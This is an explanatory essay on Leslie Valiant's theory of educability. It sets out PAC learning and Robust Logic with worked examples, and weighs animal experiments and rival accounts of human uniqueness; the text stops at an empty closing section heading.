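# Leslie Valiant's theory of educability in "The Importance of Being Educable"

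## The book's question and the learning theory behind it

In *The Importance of Being Educable* (2024), Leslie Valiant asks which cognitive capability let humans, and no other species, build civilizations. His answer is *educability*, his name for the combined ability to learn from experience, learn theories through instruction, and chain together and apply both kinds of knowledge. Valiant is a professor of computer science and applied mathematics at Harvard. He received the 2010 Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, for work that includes his theory of "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, which mathematically defines what it takes to generalize from examples.

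Valiant thinks this question is more tractable than it looks because humans evolved fast. He told Guy Kawasaki on the podcast Remarkable People, in the episode *Leslie Valiant*, that the capability must have appeared within a short stretch of evolutionary time, and he takes this as a reason to think that someone could write it down. He also expects to find it in everybody, as he wants to separate people from other species, not from each other.

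### Why not intelligence?

Valiant rejects the obvious rival answer, intelligence, because people don't agree on what the word means. In *The Parameters of Educability* (2024), a short technical paper that follows up the book, he complains that intelligence has no widely accepted *behavioral definition*, meaning a statement of what a person or machine must do to count as having it. Learning from examples does have one, which is that the learner classifies new examples better after seeing some labeled ones. Valiant told the Remarkable People podcast that his book quotes a report in which twenty-four experts on intelligence all defined it somewhat differently.

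In Valiant's view, the IQ test doesn't supply the missing definition because the idea behind it came from correlations in school performance. In the early 1900s, psychologists noticed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. Charles Spearman treated the common core of those correlations as general intelligence. In the unSILOed Podcast interview *The Ingredients That Make Up Human and Artificial Educability*, Valiant calls the result "a purely statistical notion". It doesn't specify how to recognize an intelligent person, so there is no principled way to decide which questions belong on the test.

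His favorite example of the problem is the SAT, the American college admissions test. The "A" once stood for "aptitude" and later for "assessment", and it now officially stands for nothing. He told Remarkable People that colleges are buying a brand based on a correlation between scores and something else. A food label with the same kind of evidence would report only a correlation between eating the contents and feeling less hungry afterwards, which would not satisfy many shoppers.

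One reply is that people used thermometers long before anyone could say what temperature was, and a score that predicts college grades is useful to a college whatever it measures. Valiant grants that such a score is useful, but adds that many other tests would also correlate with grades. His complaint has more force in engineering, where a correlation doesn't give engineers a goal to work toward. By his account, artificial intelligence progressed once researchers took up the narrower goal of learning from examples. From the mid-1980s they shared datasets and compared algorithms by how well each one predicted new cases. Neural networks did badly on the small datasets of the time and became competitive as the datasets grew. This history is decent evidence that a definite goal helps engineers, but much weaker evidence for Valiant's further claim that the concept of intelligence is useless for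 understanding people.

### Probably approximately correct

Valiant spent about ten years on computational complexity, the study of how inherently hard problems are for computers, before he turned to learning. He told the physicist Sean Carroll on the podcast Mindscape that he thought complexity theory was no good if it could not help with the basic problems of the mind and of AI. So he looked for the most fundamental topic in AI and settled on learning. *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) gave the definition that much of the later theory of machine learning builds on.

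The paper closes with an example that shows how the definition works. In a world of robots and elephants, a robot that can recognize elephants teaches the other robots by exclaiming "elephant" whenever one appears.

Suppose a robot meets things at random, each described by *n* yes/no attributes, such as whether it is grey or has tusks, and labelled as an elephant or not. The robot doesn't know how often each sort of thing turns up, and these frequencies (the *distribution*) can be anything as long as they stay fixed. The robot starts with a class of candidate rules, H, and in the simplest version one of them is the true one. After *m* examples it must pick a rule. The error of that rule is the probability that it will mislabel the next thing drawn from the same distribution.

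"Approximately" means that the robot's error must be at most ε, a small number fixed in advance. Requiring zero error would be unreasonable, because some kinds of thing are so rare that the robot will probably never have seen them. "Probably" means that the robot must reach this error with probability at least 1−δ, where δ is another small number. It can't be expected to succeed every time, because it may by chance get a very unusual set of examples. The learner must meet these requirements for every distribution and every true rule in H, however small ε and δ are.

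The learner must also do this in a feasible number of steps, which for Valiant means in *polynomial time*. A procedure runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. When n is 100, n³ is one million, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. A computer doing a billion steps a second would need about forty trillion years to complete that many. In PAC learning, the number of steps must be polynomial in n, 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the rule. As Valiant explained on Mindscape, the condition on ε means that further work must keep improving the predictions at a reasonable rate, along an algebraic curve.

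(The 1984 version differs in detail from the one that textbooks now use. The learner there receives only positive examples, sometimes with an "oracle" that answers questions about further cases, and a single parameter does the work of both ε and δ.)

How many examples does the robot need? For a finite class of rules there is a short answer, and Roth, in *Explaining ML Generalization*, a set of course notes from the University of Pennsylvania, derives it in a few lines. Call a rule bad if its error is greater than ε. A bad rule agrees with one random example with probability less than 1−ε, and with *m* independent examples with probability less than (1−ε)ᵐ. There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them agrees with all the examples is less than |H|(1−ε)ᵐ. If the robot picks a rule that fits everything it has seen, this is its chance of ending up with a bad one. Requiring that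 chance to be no more than δ, and solving for *m*, gives

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

Suppose there are ten attributes and each candidate rule is a conjunction, a list of requirements joined by "and", such as "has tusks, and is grey, and does not have feathers". A rule can require each attribute to be present, require it to be absent, or ignore it, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible rules. Suppose also that the robot must reach an error of at most 10 percent (ε = 0.1) with 95 percent confidence (δ = 0.05). The natural logarithms of 59,049 and 1/δ = 20 are about 10.99 and 3.00. Their sum, multiplied by 1/ε = 10, is about 139.8, so 140 examples suffice.

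The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible rules, so a learner can choose among a huge number of rules using relatively few examples. With 100 attributes there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ conjunctions, and Roth puts the requirement at about 1,130 examples. Raising the confidence from 95 to 99 percent takes only about 15 more, but halving the allowed error, ε, doubles the total.

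The formula gives the number of examples needed, but not the time it takes to find a rule that fits them. For conjunctions, finding one is easy. The robot starts with a rule that requires every attribute to be both present and absent, which makes twenty requirements. Each time an elephant appears, the robot strikes out every requirement that the elephant fails to meet. After 140 examples it has made at most 2,800 checks. The remaining requirements include all the true ones, so the robot never mistakes anything else for an elephant, though it may occasionally fail to recognize one. Valiant proved in 1984 that a more general version of this method works for any rule that joins clauses by "and", provided each clause offers at most some fixed number of alternatives.

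The robot does not need to know the distribution, and the 1984 paper illustrates why with an urn full of marbles of several kinds in unknown proportions. With ten kinds, Valiant's bound implies that about 2,900 draws are enough, whatever the proportions, to be 99 percent sure of having seen kinds that make up at least 99 percent of the marbles. Any kind that has not appeared by then is probably rare, and a rare kind will seldom cause a mistake later.

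### What the guarantee leaves out

The bound ε limits the average error across cases. Suppose tuskless elephants are rare and the robot has met none. Its rule may well include "has tusks", and it will then be wrong about every tuskless elephant while its overall error stays well within the 10 percent limit. Valiant said on Mindscape that the guarantee is very weak for any single case, so anyone who uses AI where safety is critical should be very careful.

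Valiant also thinks that PAC learning solves, in one definite sense, the problem of induction, which is the problem of what justifies drawing conclusions about new cases from old ones. This seems right only with his own qualification that the solution holds within the domain for which computer scientists intended it. The proof assumes that future examples come from the same distribution as past ones. David Hume questioned exactly that assumption, and a Humean can accept the mathematics and still question it. If the assumption holds, the theory explains how much one can learn and how much data and computation the learning requires.

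Some things, however, are probably impossible for any learner to learn, even in a world that doesn't change. Valiant calls cryptography the "flip side" of learning. If an eavesdropper who had seen many messages along with their encrypted forms could generalize from those pairs to new messages, the cipher would be worthless. So a good cipher has to be a function that is easy to compute with the key and infeasible to learn from examples. Valiant made this argument informally in 1984. Kearns and Valiant later turned it into theorems in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, showing that an efficient learner for certain classes of functions could be used to break several well-known public-key cryptosystems. These results are conditional, since nobody has proved that the ciphers are secure. But given how much effort has gone into breaking ciphers, they are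 still strong reasons to think that unlearnable functions exist.

The wide range of learning problems between the easy and the hopeless is not well understood. Children learn the meanings of words with little effort, but people took a very long time to work out the laws of physics from the night sky. Large language models (LLMs), the great recent success of learning from examples, are AI systems that first learn to predict the next piece of a text. In *Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models*, Valiant (2026) counts this training as PAC learning, but says that no one has characterized what makes natural language so learnable.

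The limits matter for the book because they bear on the purpose of teaching. Valiant argued in 1984 that if a learner can acquire only fairly simple concepts from examples, the only way to convey a complicated concept is to build it up from simple ones. A good teacher would have to pick out the intermediate concepts, name them and put them in order, much as a programmer does. Valiant's 1984 paper deliberately set aside knowledge that arrives as explicit instructions, but the book, forty years later, includes instruction as one part of educability.

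### Two standards for a model of the mind

Valiant wants to do for cognition as a whole what PAC learning did for generalization. He requires any model that does this to be what he calls *scalable* and *robust*.

A scalable model needs a mathematical statement of what the capability achieves, in terms of inputs and outputs, and a known way to achieve it in polynomial time. The second requirement rules out most earlier attempts to formalize thought, including logical reasoning, which Valiant said on Mindscape turned out to be computationally intractable. A brain has to handle an enormous amount of information, so a theory cannot describe what the brain does if carrying it out would take longer than the age of the universe.

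Robustness is the less familiar idea. Valiant's model for it is the Turing machine, an imaginary device that Alan Turing described in 1936. The machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, one at a time, following a finite table of rules. Turing designed it to capture what people mean by mechanical calculation. Other mathematicians tried to capture the same notion in very different ways, and none of their devices could compute anything that a Turing machine could not. That agreement is the best reason to think Turing had found a real phenomenon and not just a definition. A model is robust in this sense if variants with the same intent turn out to be equivalent. Valiant adds a second sense, in which many different algorithms can reach the same stated goal. PAC learning is robust in both senses. Researchers have proved many variants of its definition equal in power, and neural networks and decision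 trees are two of the many ways to pursue its goal.

Valiant also uses these standards to answer the complaint that a book about humans should contain experiments on humans. In 1958 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about them. That didn't happen, and Valiant suggests that the field first needed a more nuanced view of computation that accounts for the scale of cognition.

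It is less certain that educability meets the second standard as well as PAC learning does. The equivalences for PAC learning and Turing machines are theorems, while for educability Valiant offers an argument for some confidence. He told Mindscape that someone who set out tomorrow to express similar ideas would probably arrive at much the same model.

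## The three parts of educability and how they work together

In *The Parameters of Educability*, Valiant defines educability by three *pillars*: (A) learning from experience, (B) being teachable by instruction, and (C) chaining together and applying what was learned through A and B. For all three, the learner must have a *Mind's Eye*, a working memory that can hold several objects and the relations among them, and be able to use symbolic names freely.

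Each pillar has a formal model. Pillar A's is PAC learning, and pillar B's is universal Turing computation. Turing showed that one fixed machine can do the work of any other Turing machine if its tape carries a description of that machine along with the input. Someone who reads a recipe once and then cooks from it does something similar, with the recipe as the description and the ingredients as the input. Under pillar A, a child would have to learn long division from many worked answers. Pillar B lets the child take in the procedure once and then use it to divide new numbers.

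Pillar B does not make the other two redundant. A universal machine can run any program, including one that learns, but somebody has to supply that program. A creature with pillar B alone could not learn to recognize a chair until a teacher had explained a learning algorithm to it.

Pillar C combines pieces of knowledge that the learner may have acquired years apart. In a lecture at Oxford, Valiant (2019) asked whether Aristotle had a cell phone. Most people can answer at once, though they probably haven't read thousands of sentences about Aristotle's possessions. They seem to combine what they know about when he lived with what they know about when phones appeared. Valiant admits that this explanation is based on introspection. His formal model for pillar C is Robust Logic, a system for reasoning with rules that are only approximately right because they were learned. He published it in 2000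 in *Robust logics*, with a proof that both the learning and the reasoning take polynomial time.

Valiant claims that the three pillars together describe a uniquely human capability, but that no two of them do. Without learning from experience (A), a learner would know only what a teacher could put into words, which leaves out most of what it takes to recognize a face. Without learning from instruction (B), it would have to rediscover everything its ancestors knew. Without the ability to combine what it learns in both ways (C), it would have many separate skills that never worked together.

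### A scene in the Mind's Eye

A situation held in the Mind's Eye is a *scene*. It consists of *tokens*, which are blank placeholders for objects, and *attributes*, which are properties of single tokens or relations among several. In his 2026 paper on language models, Valiant gives the example of a text in which Bob insulted Joe, Sue likes Joe, and Sue took revenge on Bob:

Insulted(x, y) & Likes(z, y) & Revenges(z, x) & Bob(x) & Joe(y) & Sue(z)

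Names are attributes too. The token x is a placeholder that currently has the attribute of being Bob, and the system can clear it a moment later and reuse it for someone else.

*A Neuroidal Architecture for Cognitive Computation* (Valiant, 1998) suggested a limit of about ten objects in a scene. Valiant now compares this limit to the "seven plus or minus two" items that psychologists have found people can keep in mind. Scenes are small because, to apply a rule about three objects, the system has to try every way of matching the rule to the objects in the scene. There are 1,000 ways with ten objects and a billion with a thousand. In the Oxford lecture, Valiant offered this growth in computation as the explanation of why people can consider so little at once despite their enormous long-term memories. The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't prove that human working memory is small for this reason.

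Robust Logic also limits words such as "all" and "exists" to the objects in the current scene. In classical logic, "all men are mortal" covers every man who ever lived, and nobody has checked them all.

### Why a learned rule runs both ways

After many scenes like Bob's, a learner might arrive at this rule:

∀x ∀z [∃y (Insulted(x, y) & Likes(z, y)) ⇒ Revenges(z, x)]

The symbol ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is", and ⇒ means "implies". In words, for any x and z, if x insulted somebody z likes, then z will take revenge on x.

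PAC learning doesn't produce rules of this form, because it tests a learner on negative examples as well as positive ones. The learner has to predict when people will take revenge and also when they won't. Suppose people take revenge in 100 scenes out of 1,000, and an insult to a friend explains only 30 of those cases. The one-way rule could be true without exception and still give no help with the other 70. So a learned rule has to cover nearly all the circumstances that lead to revenge:

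∀x ∀z [{∃y (DoesBadTo(x, y) & Likes(z, y))} OR {…} OR {…} ≈ Revenges(z, x)]

The sign ≈ means that the two sides are approximately equivalent, agreeing in nearly all scenes. Valiant has replaced "Insulted" with the broader "DoesBadTo", and the other brackets hold further conditions, which might include x having harmed z directly. The left side can be whatever a learning algorithm produces, including a neural network, so it need not be a readable list. In the Oxford lecture he pictured a mind as tens of thousands of such classifiers, perhaps one for each word in the dictionary, each predicting its own concept from the others.

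A learner can use the same examples to learn all of these rules. Cheng (2018), in *AI Reasoning Systems*, a review of work that combines learning with logic, reproduces the proof. To learn N rules at once, the learner need only replace δ, the permitted chance of failure, with δ/N in the formula for the number of examples. The robot in the previous section needed 140 examples to learn one rule about ten attributes. By the same formula, it could learn 1,000 such rules together from 209 examples.

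### Chaining a learned rule with a taught one

Valiant's example has only one rule. To bring in the other pillars, suppose a friend tells the learner that people stop speaking to anyone who takes revenge on them:

∀x ∀z [Revenges(z, x) ⇒ StopsSpeakingTo(x, z)]

The learner has seen no examples of this. It takes in the sentence once and stores it as a rule. If it has no attribute for no longer speaking to somebody, it creates one under that name, which requires the free use of symbolic names.

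Now the learner meets a scene in which Bob has insulted Joe and Sue likes Joe, and nothing more has happened. The revenge rule applies, so the learner adds Revenges(z, x) to the scene. The updated scene meets the condition of the silence rule, so the learner also adds StopsSpeakingTo(x, z), which predicts that Bob will stop speaking to Sue. Pillar A supplied the revenge rule, pillar B supplied the silence rule, and pillar C combined them. Valiant described planning in much the same way on the Mindscape podcast: a person imagines a situation, uses one piece of knowledge to predict what an action would lead to, and then uses another to decide what to do next.

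### How far a chain can be trusted

Either rule may be wrong, so the learner needs a reason to trust the conclusion. Robust Logic provides a guarantee, called *soundness*, that the errors of the rules used bound the error of a conclusion reached by chaining them.

Suppose each rule is wrong in at most 10 percent of scenes. In 1,000 scenes, the revenge rule and the silence rule each fail in at most 100, so at most 200 scenes contain a failure. The conclusion is therefore right in at least 80 percent of scenes, the figure Valiant gives. This holds even if the rules don't fail independently, because 20 percent is the worst case, in which they never fail in the same scene.

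Because the errors add up, long chains need very accurate rules. Ten rules that are each wrong in up to 10 percent of scenes give an error bound of 100 percent, which is no guarantee. The chain might still do better, since if the ten rules failed independently, all of them would be right in about 35 percent of scenes. Ten rules at 1 percent give a bound of 10 percent. In the formula for PAC learning, cutting the allowed error to a tenth takes ten times as many examples, so a learner with more data can use longer chains. Valiant (2008) likewise says in *Knowledge Infusion* that the bound on the errors shrinks as more effort goes into learning.

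In this arithmetic, a rule counts as wrong in a scene if any of its applications there is wrong. Cheng's proof accounts for this by multiplying the error by the number of ways to match a rule to the objects. With ten objects and rules about pairs, there are 100 ways. To keep the total error of ten rules within 10 percent, each rule could be wrong in at most one application in 10,000. The requirement is still polynomial, but few rules about human behavior are that accurate.

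The silence rule is also uncertain, because a friend supplied it without an error rate. In his 1998 report, Valiant treats such rules as working hypotheses that the system can use immediately and test later against what it observes. Until the system has tested the rule, the 80 percent guarantee depends on the friend being right.

The guarantee also requires the distribution of scenes to stay stable while the learner updates them. The revenge rule changes the scene before the silence rule applies. If scenes with a predicted act of revenge differ from scenes in which people actually took revenge, the silence rule may be wrong far more than 10 percent of the time.

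An experiment by Loizos Michael and Valiant, which Cheng describes, suggests that this condition matters in practice. They used about half a million sentences from news articles to test how well a system could predict a missing word. One set of rules first added predicted facts to the sentences, and the system then learned a further rule for each target word. When they enriched both the training and test sentences this way, average accuracy rose slightly, from 78.7 to 80.2 percent, and accuracy improved for about 73 percent of the 268 target words. Enriching only one of the two sets produced no notable results, which Cheng attributes to the mismatch between training and testing. On this explanation, a rule works better in a chain if the learner acquired it from the kind of scenes that chaining produces.

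Finally, the error bound is an average over all scenes, like the one in PAC learning. Suppose that Bob is Sue's boss in 5 percent of scenes, and that Sue would never take revenge on her boss. The chain can fail in all of those scenes and still be well within its 20 percent error bound, so someone who used it only to predict quarrels with bosses could be wrong every time.

### Living with contradictions

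Classical logic offers a stronger guarantee, because true premises lead only to true conclusions, however long the chain of reasoning. But the premises must be true without exception, and they must also be consistent, because anything follows from a contradiction. A large body of knowledge learned from the world will hardly ever meet either requirement.

In a standard puzzle from early AI, Quakers are pacifists, Republicans are not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. A classical system would have to repair these rules before it could safely use them, but in the Oxford lecture Valiant recommended keeping both and not worrying. If the exception matters enough, the learner will meet it in its examples and learn that Quakers other than Nixon are pacifists. In the version of Robust Logic that Cheng sets out, the procedure marks a point about a scene as undecided when two rules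 contradict each other on it.

Robust Logic also handles conclusions that people take back. People who are told that Tweety is a bird conclude that Tweety flies, then change their minds when they hear that Tweety is a penguin. In classical logic, a new premise can never remove an old conclusion. In the same lecture, Valiant said that this paradox disappears once one considers where the rule that birds fly came from. The learner acquired it from scenes that left most things unspecified, and if Tweety were a penguin, somebody would probably have mentioned it. Hearing that Tweety is a bird, with no mention of a penguin, is therefore good evidence that Tweety flies.

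Tolerance creates its own problem when there are very many rules. If a mind has 100,000 classifiers and each is right 99 percent of the time, about 1,000 of them will be wrong in an average scene, and some will indicate a dog where others indicate a horse. In his 1998 report, Valiant proposes learning a further layer of rules about which classifier should override which. This can work if the learner has seen enough past conflicts and how they turned out, so it again depends on having the right examples.

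### The choices that the definition leaves open

Anyone building an educable machine would still have to make many decisions, which Valiant calls *parameters*. They include a policy on which sources to believe, but three others directly affect how the Mind's Eye works.

Robust Logic supplies a way to apply rules but leaves open which rules of reasoning to use. Valiant lists several methods that people find useful, such as attributing causes, attributing motives, arguing from situations that never occurred, and calculating with probabilities. Some may be inborn, and attributing motives may be common among animals. Others had to be discovered and then taught. Valiant thinks that in the Age of Reason a few scientists adopted specific methods of argument that happened to work well in physics, rather than people becoming better at reasoning in general.

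Another parameter is how working memory is managed. The Mind's Eye has a fixed number of tokens, so something has to determine which ones to free when the scene changes. Primate species seem to differ in how quickly they refresh their working memory. In 1883 Francis Galton described his own ideas as waiting in an "ante-chamber" until the thoughts already in his mind summoned them. An educable machine would need exact rules for this, and Valiant doesn't commit to any.

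The learner also needs a way to form new concepts. A teacher can name a new attribute and supply examples or a definition. Without a teacher, the learner can combine attributes it already has, for instance by joining two of them with "and". A thousand attributes make 499,500 pairs, so it needs a policy about which to keep. It could keep the surprising pairs, the unusually frequent ones, or every pair that has occurred at least three times, which would let it learn more at a higher computational cost. It can also build a concept out of relations within a scene:

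∃x (Tusk(x) & PartOf(x, y))

This is true of y if the scene contains a tusk that is part of y, and a learner could use it to define "elephant", which can then appear in rules like any other attribute. But Valiant said in the Oxford lecture that it is very hard to learn a concept from others you only half understand, so a student who hasn't learned what "commutative" means gets little from an example of a commutative group.

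Valiant infers from the number of parameters that no single scale, such as IQ, can rank educated minds. Even if two people differed only in what they had been taught, one might know law and the other chemistry, and no single measure could meaningfully compare them. This is a good argument against a complete ranking but a weaker one against a partial ranking. No ratio of memory to speed is best for every computer, but a computer with more memory and a faster clock than another will still outperform it at almost everything. The correlation between school subjects that Spearman started from also still stands, since many separate parameters can vary together.

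A critic might also object that Valiant's definition leaves so many choices open that it may not be much more precise than having no definition, which is his own complaint about intelligence. Valiant replies that the multiplicity is "not a bug" and reflects the variety of human thought. He points out that computers differ in memory and clock rate, and machine learning systems in their algorithms and data, yet no one concludes that computation or learning is ill-defined.

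The reply works for any one educable system, because the definition specifies exactly what the system must do once someone has fixed its parameters. It works less well for the general concept. Valiant allows parameters to restrict which rules an entity can be taught and how many it can learn, so universal computation doesn't separate creatures that can be taught anything from those that can't as sharply as it seems to. With low enough settings, an animal that learned from experience, followed a few simple instructions and combined the two might count as slightly educable. Valiant needs a threshold to separate humans from other species, and the three pillars don't provide one.

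## Whether educability explains human uniqueness, and the weakness it brings

Valiant thinks only humans have all three pillars of educability working together, as in a student who sits through thirty lectures on quantum mechanics and can then use the results of other people's experiments. He does not claim that any one part of educability is unique to humans. On Mindscape he said that whatever single feature people propose, some animal turns out to have it. On Remarkable People, Guy Kawasaki asked him about chimpanzees that used a fallen tree to escape from a zoo enclosure. The first chimpanzee worked out how and the rest copied it. Valiant called them smart but not educable. He accepts that some apes can repeat a complicated series of actions after a demonstration, which is almost like following instructions.

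Valiant's case is most persuasive as an account of how knowledge grows, because people can teach others whatever they work out by chaining. This would also explain why civilization came so late. He guesses that humans had the capability 300,000 years ago, or that an earlier species had it, and that it brought benefits only once people had enough knowledge to share. He sees no evidence that any mutation has spread through the whole human population in the last tens of thousands of years, so a new biological capability can't explain farming.

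This snowball effect explains the delay, but it also makes educability hard to date, because one would expect little evidence of it for a long time whether it appeared 300,000 or two million years ago. Planer and Tennie (2025), in *Magnus Enquist et al.'s The Human Evolutionary Transition*, find few or no clear signs of accumulating culture until about 800,000 years ago or later, and Valiant's theory could accommodate either date.

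Because humans evolved quickly, Valiant also suspects that the change was small, perhaps a joining of abilities that already existed separately. He had earlier modeled Darwinian evolution as a restricted form of PAC learning, in *Probably Approximately Correct* (2013). In this model, survival gives a species feedback similar to labeled examples, but evolution can use only statistics, such as how well a variant does on average, and not individual cases. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, who reviewed that book in SIAM News (2013), doubted that the model was useful, because small changes in how a learning problem is stated can decide whether it is learnable, so the model would have to match nature very closely. Davis also thought that it probably couldn't distinguish a process that takes 40 million years from one that takes 4 billion.

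A model that coarse can't show whether a few hundred thousand years would have been enough for educability to evolve. Valiant said on Mindscape that science still can't explain why evolution has worked as fast as it has. Nobody knows, for instance, whether mutations are uniformly random or follow some more sophisticated pattern. His inference that the change must have been small because it evolved quickly is therefore a reasonable guess, but his model doesn't yet support it.

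### What bees and chimpanzees learn from each other

Two experiments published in March 2024 are evidence against the view, held by many researchers, that only humans can learn from others what they could not have worked out alone.

Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, built a box with sugar solution under a clear lid. To turn the lid, a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way, which earned nothing, and then push a red tab. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for three hours a day, two of them for 12 days and one for 24, and no bee opened a box. The researchers could train demonstrators only by putting a temporary reward under the blue tab. They then let each of 15 untrained bees forage beside a demonstrator for 30 to 40 sessions of up to 20 minutes. Five learned to open the box without ever being rewarded for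 the first step.

This was less like teaching than it sounds. Some demonstrators pushed the tabs separately, while others squeezed between them in one continuous movement. All five successful learners had partners that squeezed, and none of the five bees whose partners pushed the tabs separately succeeded. Bridges and colleagues suggest that squeezing nearly merged the two steps, and that a bee following close behind made the same movement.

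van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, worked with 66 chimpanzees in two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get peanuts from a machine, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open, put the ball in, and push the drawer shut. None managed it in three months, with about 75 balls lying nearby. (The team lost much of its footage from this period to theft, so this result rests partly on what they remember seeing.) They then trained one female in each group. Over 39 two-hour sessions per group, 14 other chimpanzees learned the skill, each after watching at least nine successes. Watching was no guarantee, since a chimpanzee called Renate saw 406 successes without ever managing one.

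The chimpanzee result counts against the "zone of latent solutions" hypothesis, which holds that apes never copy know-how and only reinvent what they could have invented alone. But apes' social learning still has limits. *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools* (2023) reports that four chimpanzees failed to learn this skill from human demonstrations.

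Neither of the 2024 experiments refutes Valiant, because he never said that learning from others was enough to make humans unique. Great tits are more awkward for him, because Bridges and colleagues mention in passing that birds that already knew one step of a two-step puzzle learned the other and combined them, which is chaining on a very small scale. Planer and Tennie also describe evidence that baboons combine their knowledge of kinship and rank to interpret call sequences they have never heard before. That resembles a scene in the Mind's Eye, with several individuals and the relations among them. If some animals have small versions of all three pillars, the theory needs a threshold to separate them from humans, and it doesn't give one.

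### Rival explanations

The psychologist Michael Tomasello compares human culture to a ratchet, because people pass on each improvement faithfully enough for the next generation to build on it. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich stresses that this depends little on clever individuals. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* recounts an example that he and Richard McElreath use, Robert Burke's expedition, which set out across the Australian desert in 1860. Aboriginal people had lived there for thousands of years, but neither advanced technology nor long exposure to the desert helped the expedition.

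Henrich's account is mostly the same as Valiant's snowball, except that Henrich describes what happens in a population and Valiant describes what its members must be able to do. They may disagree about how much understanding people need for knowledge to accumulate. In laboratory studies, participants have passed designs for things like paper airplanes and baskets down a chain. According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* (2024), teaching and language make improvement more likely, but designs can improve even when nobody understands why they work, provided people copy the successful ones. A lot of practical knowledge could therefore accumulate with little reasoning from anyone, though physics probably could not.

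Tomasello's later proposal conflicts with Valiant's more directly. He attributes human uniqueness to *shared intentionality*, the ability and desire to form joint goals and attend to things together, as when a baby points at a dog just so that a parent will look too. Valiant's definition includes no such desire, and a solitary machine could satisfy it. Planer and Tennie note that apes raised by people don't acquire many human skills, even with long training. A lack of willing teachers therefore can't be the whole difference between apes and humans. But this doesn't decide between the two theories, since such apes might lack either the ability to be taught or the motivation to learn as partners.

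Language is an obvious rival explanation because most instruction depends on it. Noam Chomsky argues that a small genetic change gave humans an operation that joins two expressions into a new one and can be applied again to the result. Valiant's definition requires the free use of symbolic names but doesn't explain where that ability came from. If Chomsky is right, educability may be one of the effects of language.

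Magnus Enquist, Stefano Ghirlanda and Johan Lind propose a different cause of human uniqueness in *The Human Evolutionary Transition* (2023), the book that Planer and Tennie review. With ten possible actions, there are 1,000 ways to string three together, so finding useful sequences by trial and error takes many attempts. They think that humans evolved a better memory for sequences, along with a long childhood, and that culture explains most of the remaining difference from other animals. Precise memory for order also has drawbacks, because it multiplies the situations a learner has to tell apart. Stockholm University's *Skillnaden mellan människors och djurs språk* (2025) suggests that these drawbacks may be why no other animal evolved such a memory.

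Their group tested the idea on four bonobos, which are among humanity's closest relatives (Lind, Vinken and colleagues, 2023, *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes*). The bonobos saw two colors, one after the other. They had to press one button if the colors came in a particular order, such as blue and then yellow, and another button if the order was reversed or one color appeared twice. The bonobos had not learned this after more than 2,000 trials, while human students learned it almost immediately.

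Reindl, Seed and colleagues (2025), in *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory*, objected that such sequences mean nothing to an animal. In their version, an experimenter dropped a paper towel and a reward into a tube, and the reward stayed in the tube only if the towel went in first. One of 13 chimpanzees passed, after 324 trials. In a version without that physical logic, children found the task difficult until they were 10 or 11. Lind, Wartel and colleagues (2025), in *Results from Reindl et al. (2025) support rather than challenge the sequence hypothesis*, replied that they would have predicted one slow success among the apes and the monkeys' failure in training.

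They seem right about the apes, but the children are a bigger problem. Seven-year-olds are teachable, so if they struggle with this task, success at it can't be what makes people teachable. Reindl and colleagues admit that their task also demanded self-control and working memory, so the children may have failed for other reasons. In any case, the sequence account contradicts Valiant only about what evolved, not about what people can do now. On this account, imitation and reasoning are largely products of culture, whereas Valiant thinks humans inherit the capacities for instruction and chaining.

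Cantlon and Piantadosi, in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, contradict Valiant more thoroughly. They argue that the human mind as a whole became able to handle more information and to pass more of it between systems such as memory and attention, without any special faculty evolving. The difference between humans and apes would then be one of quantity, and Valiant's three pillars would not explain it. Migliano and Vinicius (2022), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, are easier to reconcile with Valiant. They argue that teaching and the recombination of ideas evolved as adaptations to hunter-gatherer life, in which people moved often between camps and cooperated with non-relatives. That would help explain why educability evolved in humans, which Valiant's definition doesn't address.

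Morgan and Feldman (2024) give the account closest to Valiant's in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*. They point out that animal traditions accumulate too. ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024) gives the example of a young leafcutter ant queen, who takes a mouthful of her mother's fungus to start a new colony. After millions of years, the fungus in these colonies differs genetically from wild fungus. Such systems eventually reach a limit, but human culture keeps accumulating. Morgan suggests that animals may be unable to imagine long sequences of steps or goals within goals, such as those involved in making his sons' breakfast.

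Open-endedness could be the result of educability, since a creature that can follow any procedure and chain the results has no obvious limit on what it can do. The two theories largely describe the same facts. Finding an animal that could handle deeply nested goals but could not learn them from instruction would help distinguish between the two theories.

### What can one do with Plato?

Walter Cummins, in a review of Valiant's book, objects that the pillars fit practical problem-solving much better than they fit philosophy, theology or politics. A student who reads Plato's *Republic* with a good instructor is learning by instruction, but it is unclear what applying that knowledge would mean. The student could invent another ideal society, but couldn't demonstrate in the physical world that it was right, as an engineer can with a rocket.

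Valiant can answer part of this. He includes political theories among the things people learn by instruction, and he titles one section of the book "Science as a Belief System". On Mindscape he said that people easily follow a film and work out its implications, almost without caring whether it is fact or fiction. Applying the *Republic* could simply mean using Plato's criticisms of democracy to interpret an election twenty years later. Joshua Rothman gives a similar example in *What Does It Really Mean to Learn?*, his *New Yorker* essay on the book. His professor told a baffled class that they would understand *Middlemarch* when they reread it at forty, after their first divorce.

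So chaining does apply to the humanities. Cummins is still right that a bad political theory can survive for generations, unlike a bad rocket design, which fails at launch. The pillars of educability work equally well on both kinds of idea.

### A test that scores only new learning

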